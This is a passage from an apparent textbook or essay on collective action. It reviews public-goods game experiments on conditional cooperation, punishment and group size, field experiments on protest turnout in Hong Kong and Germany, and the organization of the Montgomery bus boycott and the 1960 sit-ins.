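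Some of these obstacles are not absolute. The companies in the West Basin did not need to know one another, because each could see from meters and an annual report what the rest had pumped. Levi's theory was about taxpayers, who number in the millions and are mostly strangers, so people's willingness to obey when others do may not depend on knowing them. But the state audits taxpayers and the pumpers had a court, whereas Ostrom's evidence that users can supply their own guards and penalties comes from much smaller groups.

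## Laboratory experiments on paying for a common good

In a laboratory, experimenters can remove the fines and the watchful neighbours that may have kept Valencia's farmers honest, and see how much people still contribute. Most of them use the *public-goods game*. In a common version, each of four strangers gets 20 tokens, which are worth cash, and decides in private how many to keep and how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who gave nothing. A player who gives g_i tokens therefore earns

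20 − g_i + 0.4 × (g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4)

A player who gives a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so he loses 0.6 whatever the others do, but the group gets 1.6 in total. If nobody gives anything, each player earns 20, and if they all give everything, each earns 32. A player who keeps his tokens while the other three give all of theirs earns 44 and leaves them with 24 each. A player who gives everything while the others give nothing earns 8.

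The *marginal per capita return* is what each player gets from one more token in the pot, divided by what the giver would have earned by keeping it. Here it is 0.4. A player's interest conflicts with the group's whenever this number is below 1, so that giving loses the player money, but above 1 divided by the number of players, so that giving adds to the group's total.

No player in this game gains enough to make giving alone worthwhile, and players cannot pressure one another to give. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) point out in *Public good provision by large groups* that the game therefore resembles Olson's latent groups more than his small ones, even with only four players. A player who cares only about their own earnings should give nothing, whatever the size of the group.

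### Why giving declines

Players usually give a fair amount at first and little by the end. In Weimann and colleagues' groups of eight, with a return of 0.25, players gave 42 percent of their money in the first round and 13 percent in the tenth.

Two findings count against the idea that players give less in later rounds because they slowly learn that keeping their tokens pays better. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, note that giving recovered when James Andreoni restarted the game with the same players, who could hardly have forgotten what they had learned. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, ran two experiments of 40 rounds and one of 60 with experienced players. Giving fell from 57.5 percent to 6.8 percent over the 40 rounds, and from 51 percent to 19.2 percent over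 the 60. It fell more slowly in longer games, whereas learning should depend on how many rounds people have already played, not on how long the game will last.

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr give a better explanation. They asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would give if the other three members of their group gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token and so on up to 20. The table then determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group. The students played only once, so nobody could profit from a reputation for generosity.

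Half of the 44 students were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when others gave more. Most of them gave somewhat less than the others did, and only four matched the others exactly. Thirteen students, or 30 percent, were free riders who gave nothing however much the others gave. Another 14 percent gave more as the others' contributions rose to about half of their tokens, and less after that. The remaining three students fitted none of these patterns.

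These preferences are enough to produce the decline. Suppose that three players each give whatever the rest of the group gave on average in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start with 10 tokens each, each sees an average of 6.7 and gives that in the second round. Each gives 4.4 in the third round and only about a quarter of a token by the tenth. Contributions can also decline without a free rider. If all four players give 80 percent of the others' average from the previous round, each player's contribution falls from 10 tokens to 1.3 by the tenth round.

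Fischbacher and Gächter tested this account on 140 students, who filled in the table and played ten rounds in groups that changed each round. This time 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders. In nearly every round, students gave less than they expected others to give, then lowered their expectations after seeing the result. Simulations based on their answers showed that giving would decline even if everyone were a conditional cooperator, because most people match others only in part.

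Conditional cooperation has held up well in later experiments. In *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement* (2018), Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk reviewed 17 studies that used the same table, with several thousand participants. They classified roughly three in five people as conditional cooperators and one in five as free riders.

It is less certain what the table measures. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Maxwell Burton-Chellew and two co-authors told players that the rest of their group were computers. A similar share of people still gave more when the computers did, although no other person would benefit. Some players may therefore have wrongly thought that matching the others would earn them more. The Zurich students had all answered ten test questions about the payoffs correctly, but they may still not have understood the best strategy.

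### Paying to punish

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) added a second stage to each round, in which players saw what each member had given and could spend some of their own earnings to reduce another player's. Players punished free riders heavily, and those who fell further below the group's standard lost more. When the same four people stayed together, about four in five gave all their tokens in the last round, whereas about half gave nothing when there was no punishment.

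In Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), players punished free riders even though no two players met more than once. Any benefit from a free rider's better behaviour would go to strangers in his next group, so players could not punish him in order to collect more from him later, as they might if they stayed together. Each token spent on punishment took three from the offender. A player gained 12 tokens by keeping all 20 of his, so the other three players in his group could make free riding unprofitable by spending slightly more than 4 tokens between them. Overall, 84 percent of the players punished somebody at least once, and about three-quarters of the punishments were by players who had given more than average against players who had given less.

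The experiment helps fill a gap in Olson's theory, which doesn't explain who would pay to enforce penalties. Many people evidently will, at least when it costs them little. The result also suggests that Ostrom's irrigators didn't need a private reward for every complaint they made.

But people can also punish those who give. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the same game with students in 16 cities, including Boston, Zurich, Athens, Muscat and Chengdu. Players everywhere punished free riders. In some cities they also spent heavily to punish people who had given at least as much as they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. With punishment available, average gifts ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Players punished generous people more in societies where the rule of law was weak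 and people more readily excused tax evasion and similar offences.

Punishment also costs both the punisher and the punished money. Mohammed Alsobay and three co-authors (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested it on 7,100 people under 360 combinations of rules. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43 percent gain to a 44 percent loss. Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of the effect on earnings. The original finding that punishment makes people give more therefore seems to hold, but a group with the power to punish is not necessarily better off.

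### What stays constant when the group grows

An experimenter who adds players to the game has to decide whether each player's return from a contributed token stays the same or shrinks. Suppose each token returns 0.3 to each of four players, or 1.2 in all. If the group grows to 40 and each player still gets 0.3, the good is nonrival and a token brings the group 12. If the experimenter instead keeps the group's total at 1.2, each player gets 0.03.

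Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten to separate the effect of having more players from the effect of a lower return to each player. Larger groups free rode more when the return to each player fell, but having more players made no difference by itself. Isaac and colleagues then tested groups of 40 and 100. These groups were too large for their laboratory and too expensive to pay, so most of the students played over several days for extra course credit. Three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session gave even more than those that played for credit.

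Weimann and colleagues thought the returns in the earlier experiments with 100 players, 0.3 and above, were too high to test Olson's claim. They connected laboratories at four German universities and paid everyone in cash. In groups of 60 and 100, they set the return at 0.02 or 0.04, so a player who gave a euro got back two or four cents. Across these and further experiments with groups of 8 to 60, they tested 5,160 people.

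Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, compared groups of two, three, four and eight. They also recalculated average giving in the older studies from the original data. The table below uses those averages and the averages from Weimann and colleagues, and groups the comparisons by what stayed constant.

| Study | Held constant | Smaller group gave | Larger group gave |
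|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 0.3 to each player | 4 players: 13% | 10 players: 29% |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.75 to each player | 4 players: 50% | 10 players: 46% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.3 to each player | 4 players: 18% | 100 players: 40% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 to each player | 4 players: 43% | 100 players: 38% |
| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.3 to each player | 4 players: 11% | 8 players: 23% |
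| Nosenzo and colleagues | 0.75 to each player | 2 players: 72% | 8 players: 49% |
| Weimann and colleagues | 0.02 to each player | 60 players: 11% | 100 players: 13% |
| Weimann and colleagues | 0.04 to each player | 60 players: 20% | 100 players: 23% |
| Isaac and Walker | 3 to the whole group | 4 players: 50% | 10 players: 29% |
| Weimann and colleagues | 2 to the whole group | 8 players: 27% | 100 players: 13% |
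| Weimann and colleagues | 1.2 to the whole group | 30 players: 10% | 60 players: 11% |
| Weimann and colleagues | 3.6 to the whole group | 30 players: 26% | 60 players: 26% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 30 to the whole group | 40 players: 39% | 100 players: 40% |

When the return to each player is low and stays the same as the group grows, people in larger groups give more. This is the opposite of what Olson predicted, but it makes sense if players care about one another's earnings.

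When the return is high, larger groups do no better and sometimes do worse. In an experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues, players all started by giving about three-quarters of their tokens, but giving fell faster in groups of eight than in pairs. One reason may be that a larger group is more likely to include a free rider who discourages the rest. If a quarter of people are free riders, 44 percent of pairs will contain at least one, compared with 90 percent of groups of eight. Each member of a pair also knows that the other will notice what he does.

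Weimann and colleagues concluded that large groups with tiny individual returns provide the good much as small groups do. They based this mainly on groups of 100 in which each euro contributed returned 0.04 euros to every member. Players in these groups gave 23 percent on average, not significantly less than the 27 percent in groups of eight with a return of 0.25 euros. But each euro contributed brought the larger group 4 euros in total and the smaller group only 2. When it brought both groups 2 euros, players in groups of 100 gave half as much as those in groups of eight.

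This supports a weak version of Olson's claim for goods that members must divide. In the model of self-interested members described earlier, a group twelve times as large would give about a twelfth as much per person, not half. Giving per person also doesn't always fall as the group grows, even when members divide the good. It was practically the same in groups of 30 and 60, and groups of 40 with a return of 0.03 did about as badly as groups of four with a return of 0.3.

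The experiments are stronger evidence against Olson's boldest claim, that a latent group will provide nothing without coercion or selective incentives. Weimann and colleagues' players were anonymous, and nobody could reward or punish them. In groups of 100 with a return of 0.02, they still gave 32 percent of their money in the first round. By the tenth round they gave under 4 percent, which is close to what Olson expected. A large group of strangers may therefore be able to fund a short campaign but not a permanent organization.

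Punishment might help to sustain their giving. In *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2021) compared groups of four with groups of 40. When the return to each player was the same in both group sizes, punishment worked well in both and brought larger gains in the groups of 40, even though 39 people had to decide separately whom to punish. Punishment was much less effective when the return to each player shrank as the group grew.

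### From 100 players to a nation

Contributing costs little in these games. In Weimann and colleagues' games, players had €1.20 to divide in each round and earned about €15 for an hour and a half, so even the most generous gave up little more than a euro at a time. People might be less willing to give up a day's wages or risk their jobs.

Taking part was also easy, since everyone was already at a computer and had to enter a number. The experiments that Isaac and colleagues spread over several days are more realistic in this respect. Students had to go to a computer for every round, and those who didn't automatically kept their tokens. In groups of 100, 35 to 45 percent didn't show up in each of the last five rounds. Some may have stayed away because they meant to give nothing anyway, but the slight inconvenience probably kept others from contributing.

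Players also have information that supporters of a real cause lack. The experimenter tells them exactly what each token will earn, and it always earns that amount. After every round they learn how much the others gave, which conditional cooperators need to know. A citizen who sends money to a campaign can't be sure that it will achieve anything or that others are doing their share. The campaign may also have an organized opponent who spends more in response, whereas no player in the standard game benefits if nobody contributes.

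Real groups have some advantages over laboratory groups. Players in most experiments cannot talk to one another, but Weimann and colleagues cite research showing that communication raises contributions, especially when people meet face to face. Members of a real organization can also recruit their friends, praise those who help and choose leaders.

It is hard to know what would happen with millions of people. In the sugar example, a $10 million campaign would save American consumers $3 billion a year, or about $9 each. If the savings were proportional to the money raised, a dollar given to the campaign would save the giver less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. The lowest return to a contributor in Weimann and colleagues' games was more than 20,000 times as high. But the dollar would save consumers as a whole $300, whereas a euro contributed in the groups of 100 brought the group at most four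 euros.

The predictions therefore depend on which return people respond to. One theory holds that players consider how many must give before the givers come out ahead. With a return of 0.04 in a group of 100, 25 must give. In the sugar example, only one consumer in 300 would have to give, so this theory predicts that consumers would give readily. Weimann and colleagues prefer to subtract 1/n from each player's return, where n is the group size, and treat the difference as a measure of how obvious the benefits of cooperation are. That difference is practically zero in the sugar example, so consumers should give no more than the least generous groups in the laboratory. This measure explained the laboratory results better in most of their statistical tests, but not in all of them, and no experiment has been nearly large enough for the two predictions to differ so widely.

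Concern for the common good may not be enough to make people give in a large population. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, examined a model in which people give to charity only because they care about the total it receives. As the model's population grows, the share of people who give falls toward zero, because each can rely on the gifts of others. Andreoni rejected the model because it does not fit how people give, and concluded that donors must also have other motives.

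## Field experiments on who joins a protest

Most players in public-goods games give more when they expect others to give more, but people deciding whether to join a protest may not behave the same way. A supporter who learns that a march will be larger than she expected becomes less likely to go if she is inclined to free ride, but more likely to go if she wants safety in numbers. Participation is a strategic substitute in the first case and a strategic complement in the second.

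To test whether expected turnout affects people's decision to protest, experimenters give accurate information about turnout to some people, chosen at random, and compare their attendance with everyone else's. Asking protesters what they expected cannot answer this question, because people who are keen on a cause may attend for that reason and also overestimate how many others share their enthusiasm.

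### A march in Hong Kong

Supporters of democracy in Hong Kong used to march every July 1, the anniversary of the city's return to Chinese rule. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a national security bill, and the government withdrew it. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied the much smaller march of 2016, using 1,234 students at one Hong Kong university.

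A week before the march, the students reported whether they planned to go. They also guessed what share of the students in the study planned to go and what share actually would, and earned a small bonus for each accurate guess. About 17 percent said they would go or probably would. The average guess was close to that, but individual guesses varied widely. The day before the march, the researchers told two-thirds of the students the true share who planned to go, and everyone guessed again how many would attend. Two weeks after the march, the students reported whether they had gone.

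Among students who had guessed too low, those given the figure raised their forecast of attendance by 4.5 percentage points more than similar students who were not, and their own attendance fell by 2.1 points. Among students who had guessed too high, the figure lowered forecasts by 9.5 points and raised attendance by 6.4 points. Overall, each extra point of expected turnout reduced a student's own chance of going by about 0.55 points.

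These effects depend on small numbers, however, because only 37 students, or 3 percent of the sample, marched. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who received the true figure attended, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not. If three more of those 113 had gone, the effect would have been 3.7 percentage points instead of 6.4. The effect on students who had guessed too low was significant only at the 10 percent level. The two groups did move in opposite directions, as strategic substitution predicts, which gives the results some support.

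Students may also have misreported whether they attended the march. Cantoni and colleagues checked how honestly students answered on other sensitive topics by comparing direct questions with a method that hid each person's answer. Students were as willing to admit supporting independence for Hong Kong when asked directly as when their answers were hidden, though they under-reported support for violence. Attending a legal march was probably safe to admit. Students who heard that the march was more popular than they had thought were also less likely to report attending, whereas a wish to please the researchers should have made them more likely to do so.

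### Why a larger crowd might keep people away

Olson's theory does not quite predict this result. On average, the students expected about 155,000 people to march. Even a crowd half that size is a latent group, so a purely self-interested student would have stayed at home whatever the forecast. Those who changed their plans must have cared about other people's gains, overestimated their own influence or responded to something else.

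Cantoni and colleagues proposed three explanations and found some support for each. The first is free riding. A march may need a certain number of people to win a concession or keep the movement alive, and a student who expects enough others to come has less reason to go. In line with this, more altruistic students were more likely to march, even among those with similar political views.

Fear could also have kept students away. They thought that a larger march was more likely to succeed, but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. A student who stayed away to avoid a crackdown was not free riding.

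Reputation is the third possibility. Joining a small march is a stronger sign of conviction than joining a huge one, so it may earn more respect from politically committed friends. The students who marched after learning that they had overestimated turnout had more strongly antiauthoritarian friends than the marchers who did not get the figure, but that comparison is between groups of 18 and 11 people.

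### The climate strike of September 2019

*Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) reports a similar experiment in Germany with a larger and more varied sample. The researchers recruited adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne before the global climate strike of September 20, 2019. School students had led the earlier strikes, but the organizers explicitly invited adults to this one. The researchers again told a random two-thirds of the sample how many of the others planned to attend.

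| | Hong Kong march, 2016 | German climate strike, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,234 students | 1,510 adults |
| Definitely or probably planned to go | 17% | 32.5–36.7%, depending on the city |
| Reported going | 3% | 11% |
| Effect of the true figure on expected turnout, if first guess was too low | +4.5 points | +4.2 points |
| Effect of the true figure on expected turnout, if first guess was too high | −9.5 points | −5.5 points |
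| Effect of one extra point of expected turnout on a person's own chance of going | −0.55 points | −0.67 points |

The two estimates are close, but neither is precise. Allowing for sampling error, the effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9 points in Hong Kong and from about 0.3 to 1.1 in Germany. The German participants were volunteers from a market-research panel, and a technical problem delayed their attendance reports until December.

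In the German data, people who expected a high turnout were slightly more likely to attend than people who expected a low one. A survey alone would therefore have suggested that participation was a strategic complement, but the randomly assigned information had the opposite effect.

### Paying students to march once

These experiments treat joining a protest as a single decision, whereas a movement usually needs people to come back. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) note that much of the research has this limitation. Their examples include two 2019 papers by Anselm Hager, Lukas Hensel, Johannes Hermle and Christopher Roth, one on party activists as free riders and one on movements that face a countermovement. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues therefore followed 849 students at the same Hong Kong university through two marches.

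Before the 2017 march, the researchers offered some of the students HK$350, about US$45, to help estimate the size of the crowd. The task took five minutes, but a student had to be at the march to do it. Other students got a similar offer for estimating crowds in metro stations the following weekend. This second group did not march more often, which suggests that being paid by researchers was not enough to make students more political.

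The offer of payment is a selective incentive in Olson's sense, and it led a minority of students to march. About 1 percent of the students without the offer marched in 2017, compared with about 12 percent of those with it. In 2018 nobody received an offer, but attendance was 5 percentage points higher among students who had received one in 2017. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that going to the first march because of the payment raised a student's chance of going to the second by 47 percentage points.

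Whether the effect lasted depended on a student's classmates. The researchers grouped students by subject and year of study, and varied the share who received the offer from group to group.

| Share of the group with the offer | Effect of the offer on attendance in 2017 | Effect on attendance in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| One student at most | +13 points | −3 points |
| Half | +11 points | +3 points |
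| Three-quarters | +11 points | +8 points |

In 2017 the payment raised turnout about equally in every group. A year later, it raised turnout only among students who had many classmates with the same offer. The estimated effect was negative for students who were the only ones among their classmates to get the offer, but this may be due to chance. Students without the offer were no more likely to march in 2018 if many of their classmates had been paid to go the year before. The lasting effect apparently required students to have marched themselves, along with many of their classmates.

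New friendships are a plausible reason. Paid students were more likely to report new or closer friendships with politically active people if many others in their group had the offer than if no one else did. Friends can make a march more enjoyable and can arrange when to meet and how to get there. Among paid students who planned to march in 2018, those in the groups with the most offers were by far the most likely to do so. Bursztyn and colleagues found no comparable pattern in students' political views, though their measurements were too imprecise to rule one out.

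The evidence on friendship is weaker than the evidence on attendance. Friendships increased no more where three-quarters of the group had the offer than where half did, although the effect on attendance was almost three times as large. The researchers asked about friendships after the second march, so some students may have made friends because they attended it. Only about 38 students marched in 2018, so each comparison includes few people.

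### When more marchers attract others

Other research has found that people are more likely to protest when others do. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite a study by Felipe González of the Chilean student protests of 2011, in which pupils were more likely to skip school on national protest days if others in their network did. They also cite Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei's finding that mobile phones increased protest in Africa during economic downturns, a pattern that fits strategic complements. Neither study isolates the effect of beliefs about turnout. As Cantoni and colleagues point out, people can also use phones or talk to classmates to tell each other where to meet or persuade each other that the cause is just.

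The difference between friends and strangers may explain much of the disagreement. News that thousands of strangers will march mainly affects whether a person feels needed or safe, while news that a friend will march lets them expect company and perhaps makes staying at home embarrassing. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that this is why their results differ from those of the 2016 experiment on the same campus. But neither experiment randomly informed some students about friends and others about strangers, so the explanation remains untested. In 2016, high expected turnout also discouraged students who expected a close friend to go. The information changed their attendance more than that of other students, probably because more of them were undecided.

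The risk of repression can make people more or less willing to join a protest they expect to be large. Suppose the police arrest 1,000 people whenever they break up a march. If they break up every march, a person's risk of arrest is 10 percent in a crowd of 10,000 and 1 percent in a crowd of 100,000, so people are more willing to join if they expect a larger crowd. If the police tolerate most small marches, with a 2 percent chance of a crackdown on the smaller crowd and a 60 percent chance on the larger one, the risk rises from 0.2 percent to 0.6 percent, so people are less willing to join if they expect a larger crowd. Cantoni and colleagues thought Hong Kong in 2016 was closer to the second case, and that the first case, in which participation decisions are complements, is more likely under governments that allow no protest at all.

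The incentive to join also depends on the protest's aim. In a theoretical model by Mehdi Shadmehr, free riding dominates when protesters want a modest reform, while the need to coordinate dominates when they want to overthrow the whole system. People also have a reason to skip one march in a long-running movement, since there will be another, but they have no later chance to join a single uprising that will either topple a government or end in mass arrests.

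Even at one march, the effect may depend on how many people are expected to come. If it takes 50,000 marchers to win a concession, someone who expected 20,000 and hears that 45,000 are coming has more reason to go, while someone who expected 55,000 and hears that 90,000 are coming has less. The Hong Kong students may have been in the second group, because they expected about six times as many marchers as the 26,000 who came. An experiment that moves expectations by a few points from one starting level can't show what would happen at another.

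Commitment seems to protect people only partly from these effects. When Cantoni and colleagues left out the students who had said they would definitely march, the effect shrank but remained significant, so some of the original effect probably came from those students.

### What organizers can learn

The Hong Kong and German experiments suggest that predictions of a large crowd can lower participation, at least at legal marches that belong to a continuing campaign. Organizers often make such predictions in the hope of attracting more people.

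It can also blunt a successful appeal. Suppose a campaign makes people more willing to march, so that turnout would rise by 10 percentage points if nobody changed their expectations of others. Let x be the rise that occurs once people correctly anticipate it. If the German estimate holds for everyone,

x = 10 − 0.67x

which makes x about 6. Free riding, or whatever else lies behind the estimate, cancels four-tenths of the gain. If participation were instead a strategic complement, with each expected point adding half a point, the equation would be x = 10 + 0.5x, and the same campaign would raise turnout by 20 points.

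Recruiting people together may therefore do more to sustain a movement than advertising the size of the crowd. In the American Economic Association's summary of the payment experiment, co-author Noam Yuchtman said that organizers who want people to stay committed should work through social groups. He thought social media might help hold such groups together, but the experiment did not test that. The participants were students who already shared courses and could easily meet again after the march.

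## The American civil rights movement, 1955 to 1964

Black Southerners who challenged segregation in the 1950s and early 1960s risked more than the students in the Hong Kong experiments, who gave up an afternoon to march. Black Southerners could lose their jobs, and some were killed. State and local laws separated Black people from white people on buses, in schools and in restaurants. Ending those laws would benefit every Black Southerner, including those who had taken no risks, and hardly anyone received money or services for taking part. In the ten years before Olson's book appeared, Black Southerners built one of the largest protest movements in American history, although by his reasoning they should not have protested.

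### The Montgomery bus boycott

In Montgomery, Alabama, the first ten seats of every bus were reserved for white riders, and drivers could also make Black passengers further back give up their seats. On December 1, 1955, police arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up hers. That night Jo Ann Robinson, who taught at Alabama State College, printed tens of thousands of leaflets calling for a one-day boycott on December 5, the day of Parks's trial. According to the National Humanities Center, which reprints part of her memoir, Robinson used her position as president of the Women's Political Council, a local organization of Black women, to organize the boycott. The council's members handed out the leaflets, and ministers repeated the call in church on Sunday.

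Neither the grievance nor the idea of a boycott was new. A driver had insulted Robinson in 1949, and *The Origins of the Montgomery Bus Boycott*, in Southern Changes, reports that she then learned of dozens of others, mostly women, whom drivers had treated the same way. Some older residents remembered a boycott of the city's streetcars in 1900.

About nine in ten Black passengers stayed off the buses on December 5. The leaders had planned a one-day boycott, but *Montgomery, Ala., Bus Boycott* reports that support was so strong that they decided that afternoon to continue. They founded the Montgomery Improvement Association to run the boycott. E. D. Nixon, who had posted bond for Parks, persuaded the others to put a young minister named Martin Luther King Jr. in charge, according to Facing South's *Montgomery Bus Boycott* (1981).

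Someone who doubted that others would join the one-day boycott risked only a long walk, and by Monday evening she had seen the empty buses. If the boycott was an assurance game, in which each person prefers to take part provided enough others do, the empty buses were better evidence than any leaflet that enough others would.

The boycott lasted 381 days. At first Black taxi drivers charged ten cents, the same as the bus fare. City officials then forbade them to charge less than 45 cents, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Automobiles Helped Power Civil Rights Movement*, so the Association set up a carpool for the 17,000 Black people who normally rode the buses. The carpool had about 300 cars, according to Stanford's *Montgomery Bus Boycott*, and its organizers followed the advice of a minister who had organized one during a 1953 bus boycott in Baton Rouge. Northern supporters donated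 15 station wagons to Black churches, because church-owned cars would be harder for the authorities to seize than private ones.

According to *The Walking City* (Walton, 1956), King testified in March 1956 that the boycott was costing about $3,500 a week. That is about 20 cents for each regular rider, or the price of two bus rides. The hours of walking and the danger of angering a white employer were heavier burdens. Early in 1956, bombs damaged the homes of King and Nixon.

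If each of the 17,000 had paid for two rides a day, the bus company was losing $3,400 a day, and a rider who went back would have restored 20 cents of it. Her decision had almost no effect on the outcome, so a purely self-interested rider would have needed some other reason to keep walking.

A Black resident's neighbours could have given her a selective incentive to join the Montgomery bus boycott. Anybody on the pavement could see a Black passenger on a nearly empty bus, and many would have known her from work or church. When the state tried King for organizing the boycott, the prosecution called Black witnesses who said that others had threatened them. King said that he had told people to let their conscience guide them. Both the prosecution and the defence had reason to shade the truth, but Walton adds that the witnesses later became known as "black Judases", which was itself a penalty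 for opposing the boycott.

Chong (1991), in *Collective Action and the Civil Rights Movement*, made such reputations central to his explanation of the movement. People who will deal with one another for years have reason to protect their good name, even if a single act of disloyalty would be convenient. Suppose a tired rider would pay $1 to take the bus home once, and that neighbours who see her will stop doing her favours worth f a week. If q is the chance each week that she will still be living among them the next, the favours she can expect to lose are worth

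f × q/(1 − q)

With f at 20 cents and q at 95 percent, this comes to $3.80, so she walks. If people move away so often that q is only 75 percent, it comes to 60 cents, so she rides. A settled community can therefore enforce a boycott that a population of strangers could not, as long as neighbours withdraw their favours. Snubbing somebody takes little effort, and the fact that laboratory players gave up money to punish free riders suggests that many people would do it.

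Social pressure may explain why people kept walking, but a court ruling desegregated the buses. The Association had at first asked only for a milder form of segregated seating, more courtesy and some Black drivers, and the city refused. In February 1956, Black women who had suffered under the seating rules brought a separate federal lawsuit, *Browder v. Gayle*. The Supreme Court upheld their victory that November, the same day a state judge ordered the carpool to stop. Insurers had already cancelled the policies on most of the church station wagons. The lawsuit might have succeeded without the boycott, which might itself have collapsed without the ruling.

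A lawsuit needs only a few plaintiffs and lawyers, like the small critical mass that Oliver and Marwell described, so it is much easier to explain than the boycott. But Olson's boldest claim is about whether members of a large group will contribute at all, and in Montgomery thousands contributed for about six months before a federal court ruled against segregated buses.

### Churches and bloc recruitment

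The sociologist Aldon Morris argued in *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984) that the protests grew out of institutions Black Southerners had already built, above all their churches. A church had a hall that no white landlord controlled, a weekly collection, and a minister whose congregation paid his salary, so white employers could not fire him. In Montgomery, the boycotters held regular mass meetings in churches, where they heard the news, sang, gave money and saw how many others were still walking.

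The congregations had already done most of the work of organizing, such as finding people and paying a staff, for the sake of worship. In this they resembled the lobbies in Olson's by-product theory, such as AARP, but they asked more of people. Someone could join AARP for the insurance and never think about its lobbying, while churchgoers in Montgomery had to get to work without the bus during the boycott.

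In *Social Conflict and Social Movements* (1973), Anthony Oberschall argued that movements grow quickly when they recruit whole existing groups, which he called *bloc recruitment*. An organizer who persuades 20 people a day needs 850 days to reach 17,000, while 50 ministers who each address 340 people can reach them all on one Sunday. A person approached alone must guess what others will do, whereas members of a congregation hear the appeal together and can see who stands up. They also already care what the others think of them, so the movement does not have to wait for strangers to develop that concern.

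Churches could also use their influence to keep people out of protests. Joseph H. Jackson, who led the largest Black denomination, the National Baptist Convention, opposed civil disobedience, and many ministers kept their congregations out of the movement. The presence of churches therefore cannot by itself explain why protest began in some places and not others.

### The sit-ins of 1960

On February 1, 1960, four Black students sat down at a Woolworth's lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. By the middle of April, students had held sit-ins in 66 Southern cities. Morris thought activist churches had organized most of the sit-ins. The Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), a network of ministers that had grown out of the Montgomery boycott, linked these churches. Other scholars thought students had simply copied one another.

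Both sides had studied only places where sit-ins took place. Andrews and Biggs, in *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion* (2006), compared the 66 cities that had sit-ins with 268 that did not. For each day from February 1 to April 14, they estimated the chance that a city that had not yet had a sit-in would have one. The table shows their estimates for a typical city on a Thursday, Friday or Saturday, when sit-ins were more common. The typical city had 16 Black college students and a branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the largest civil rights organization, but no other movement group.

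| Change to the typical city | Chance of a first sit-in that day |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.22% |
| An SCLC affiliate | 0.43% |
| An NAACP chapter at a college | 0.48% |
| A chapter of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) | 0.64% |
| 425 Black college students instead of 16 | 1.97% |
| One more city 100 miles away had begun sit-ins within the past week | 0.29% |
| One more city 10 miles away had begun sit-ins within the past week | 0.82% |

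The number of students made the most difference. Students were easier to mobilize than adults because they had less to lose. One of the Greensboro Four said that they had "no jobs from which to be fired". Students also lived close together on campus, where they could recruit their friends.

Organizations also mattered, but the number of NAACP members in a city had no detectable effect, even though the NAACP was far larger and richer than CORE. The CORE chapter that began the sit-ins in Tallahassee had 18 dues-paying members. Andrews and Biggs concluded that a small group of committed activists mattered more than a large membership. However, the estimate for CORE rests on only 12 cities, and its chapters may have formed where students were already eager to act.

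The evidence for Morris's account is mixed. Of the 34 cities with an SCLC affiliate, 24 had sit-ins, compared with 42 of the other 300. Other differences between the cities, such as the number of students, explain much of this gap, and the remaining effect of SCLC was not quite statistically significant. Six cities had sit-ins without any movement organization. In New Orleans, which had a member of SCLC's board, the threat of expulsion kept students at Dillard University from acting.

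Sit-ins seem to have spread from city to city through newspaper coverage. When sit-ins began in one city, other places where its newspaper circulated became nearly three times as likely to follow in the next three days, after accounting for distance. Andrews and Biggs found no sign that protest spread through personal ties between cities, but they could measure those ties only by whether colleges competed in the same athletic association, which is a crude proxy for friendship. They did not doubt that friends recruited one another within a city.

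Sit-ins in one place thus encouraged sit-ins in another, whereas students in Hong Kong were less likely to march if they expected a larger crowd. One reason may be that the benefits of sit-ins were mostly local. A sit-in in Charlotte could not desegregate a lunch counter in Raleigh, so students in Raleigh could not easily leave the protesting to others. But they could learn from Charlotte that people like them were willing to take the risk. On February 9 a student leader in Raleigh complained that the protest was spreading "all over the place and we haven't made a move yet", and sit-ins began there the next day. His remark suggests that he was also somewhat concerned about his campus's reputation.

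Biggs, in *Who Joined the Sit-Ins and Why* (2006), analysed 1962 survey answers from 255 students at Southern Black colleges. A quarter had joined the protests. Of these, a third had been insulted, threatened or assaulted, and one in six had been arrested. Students who often went to church were less likely to have joined than those who seldom went, but students in cities with activist SCLC ministers were more likely to have joined. Ministers' activism apparently mattered more than how often students attended church.

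The protesters thought worse of Southern race relations than other students did, but they were also more hopeful. They tended to believe, wrongly, that most white Southerners did not want strict segregation. The interviews took place almost two years after the first sit-ins, so taking part may have changed these beliefs. Protest also seems to have built organizations as well as resulting from them. The NAACP's college chapters in the Southeast lost 17 percent of their members in 1959, then more than doubled in 1960.

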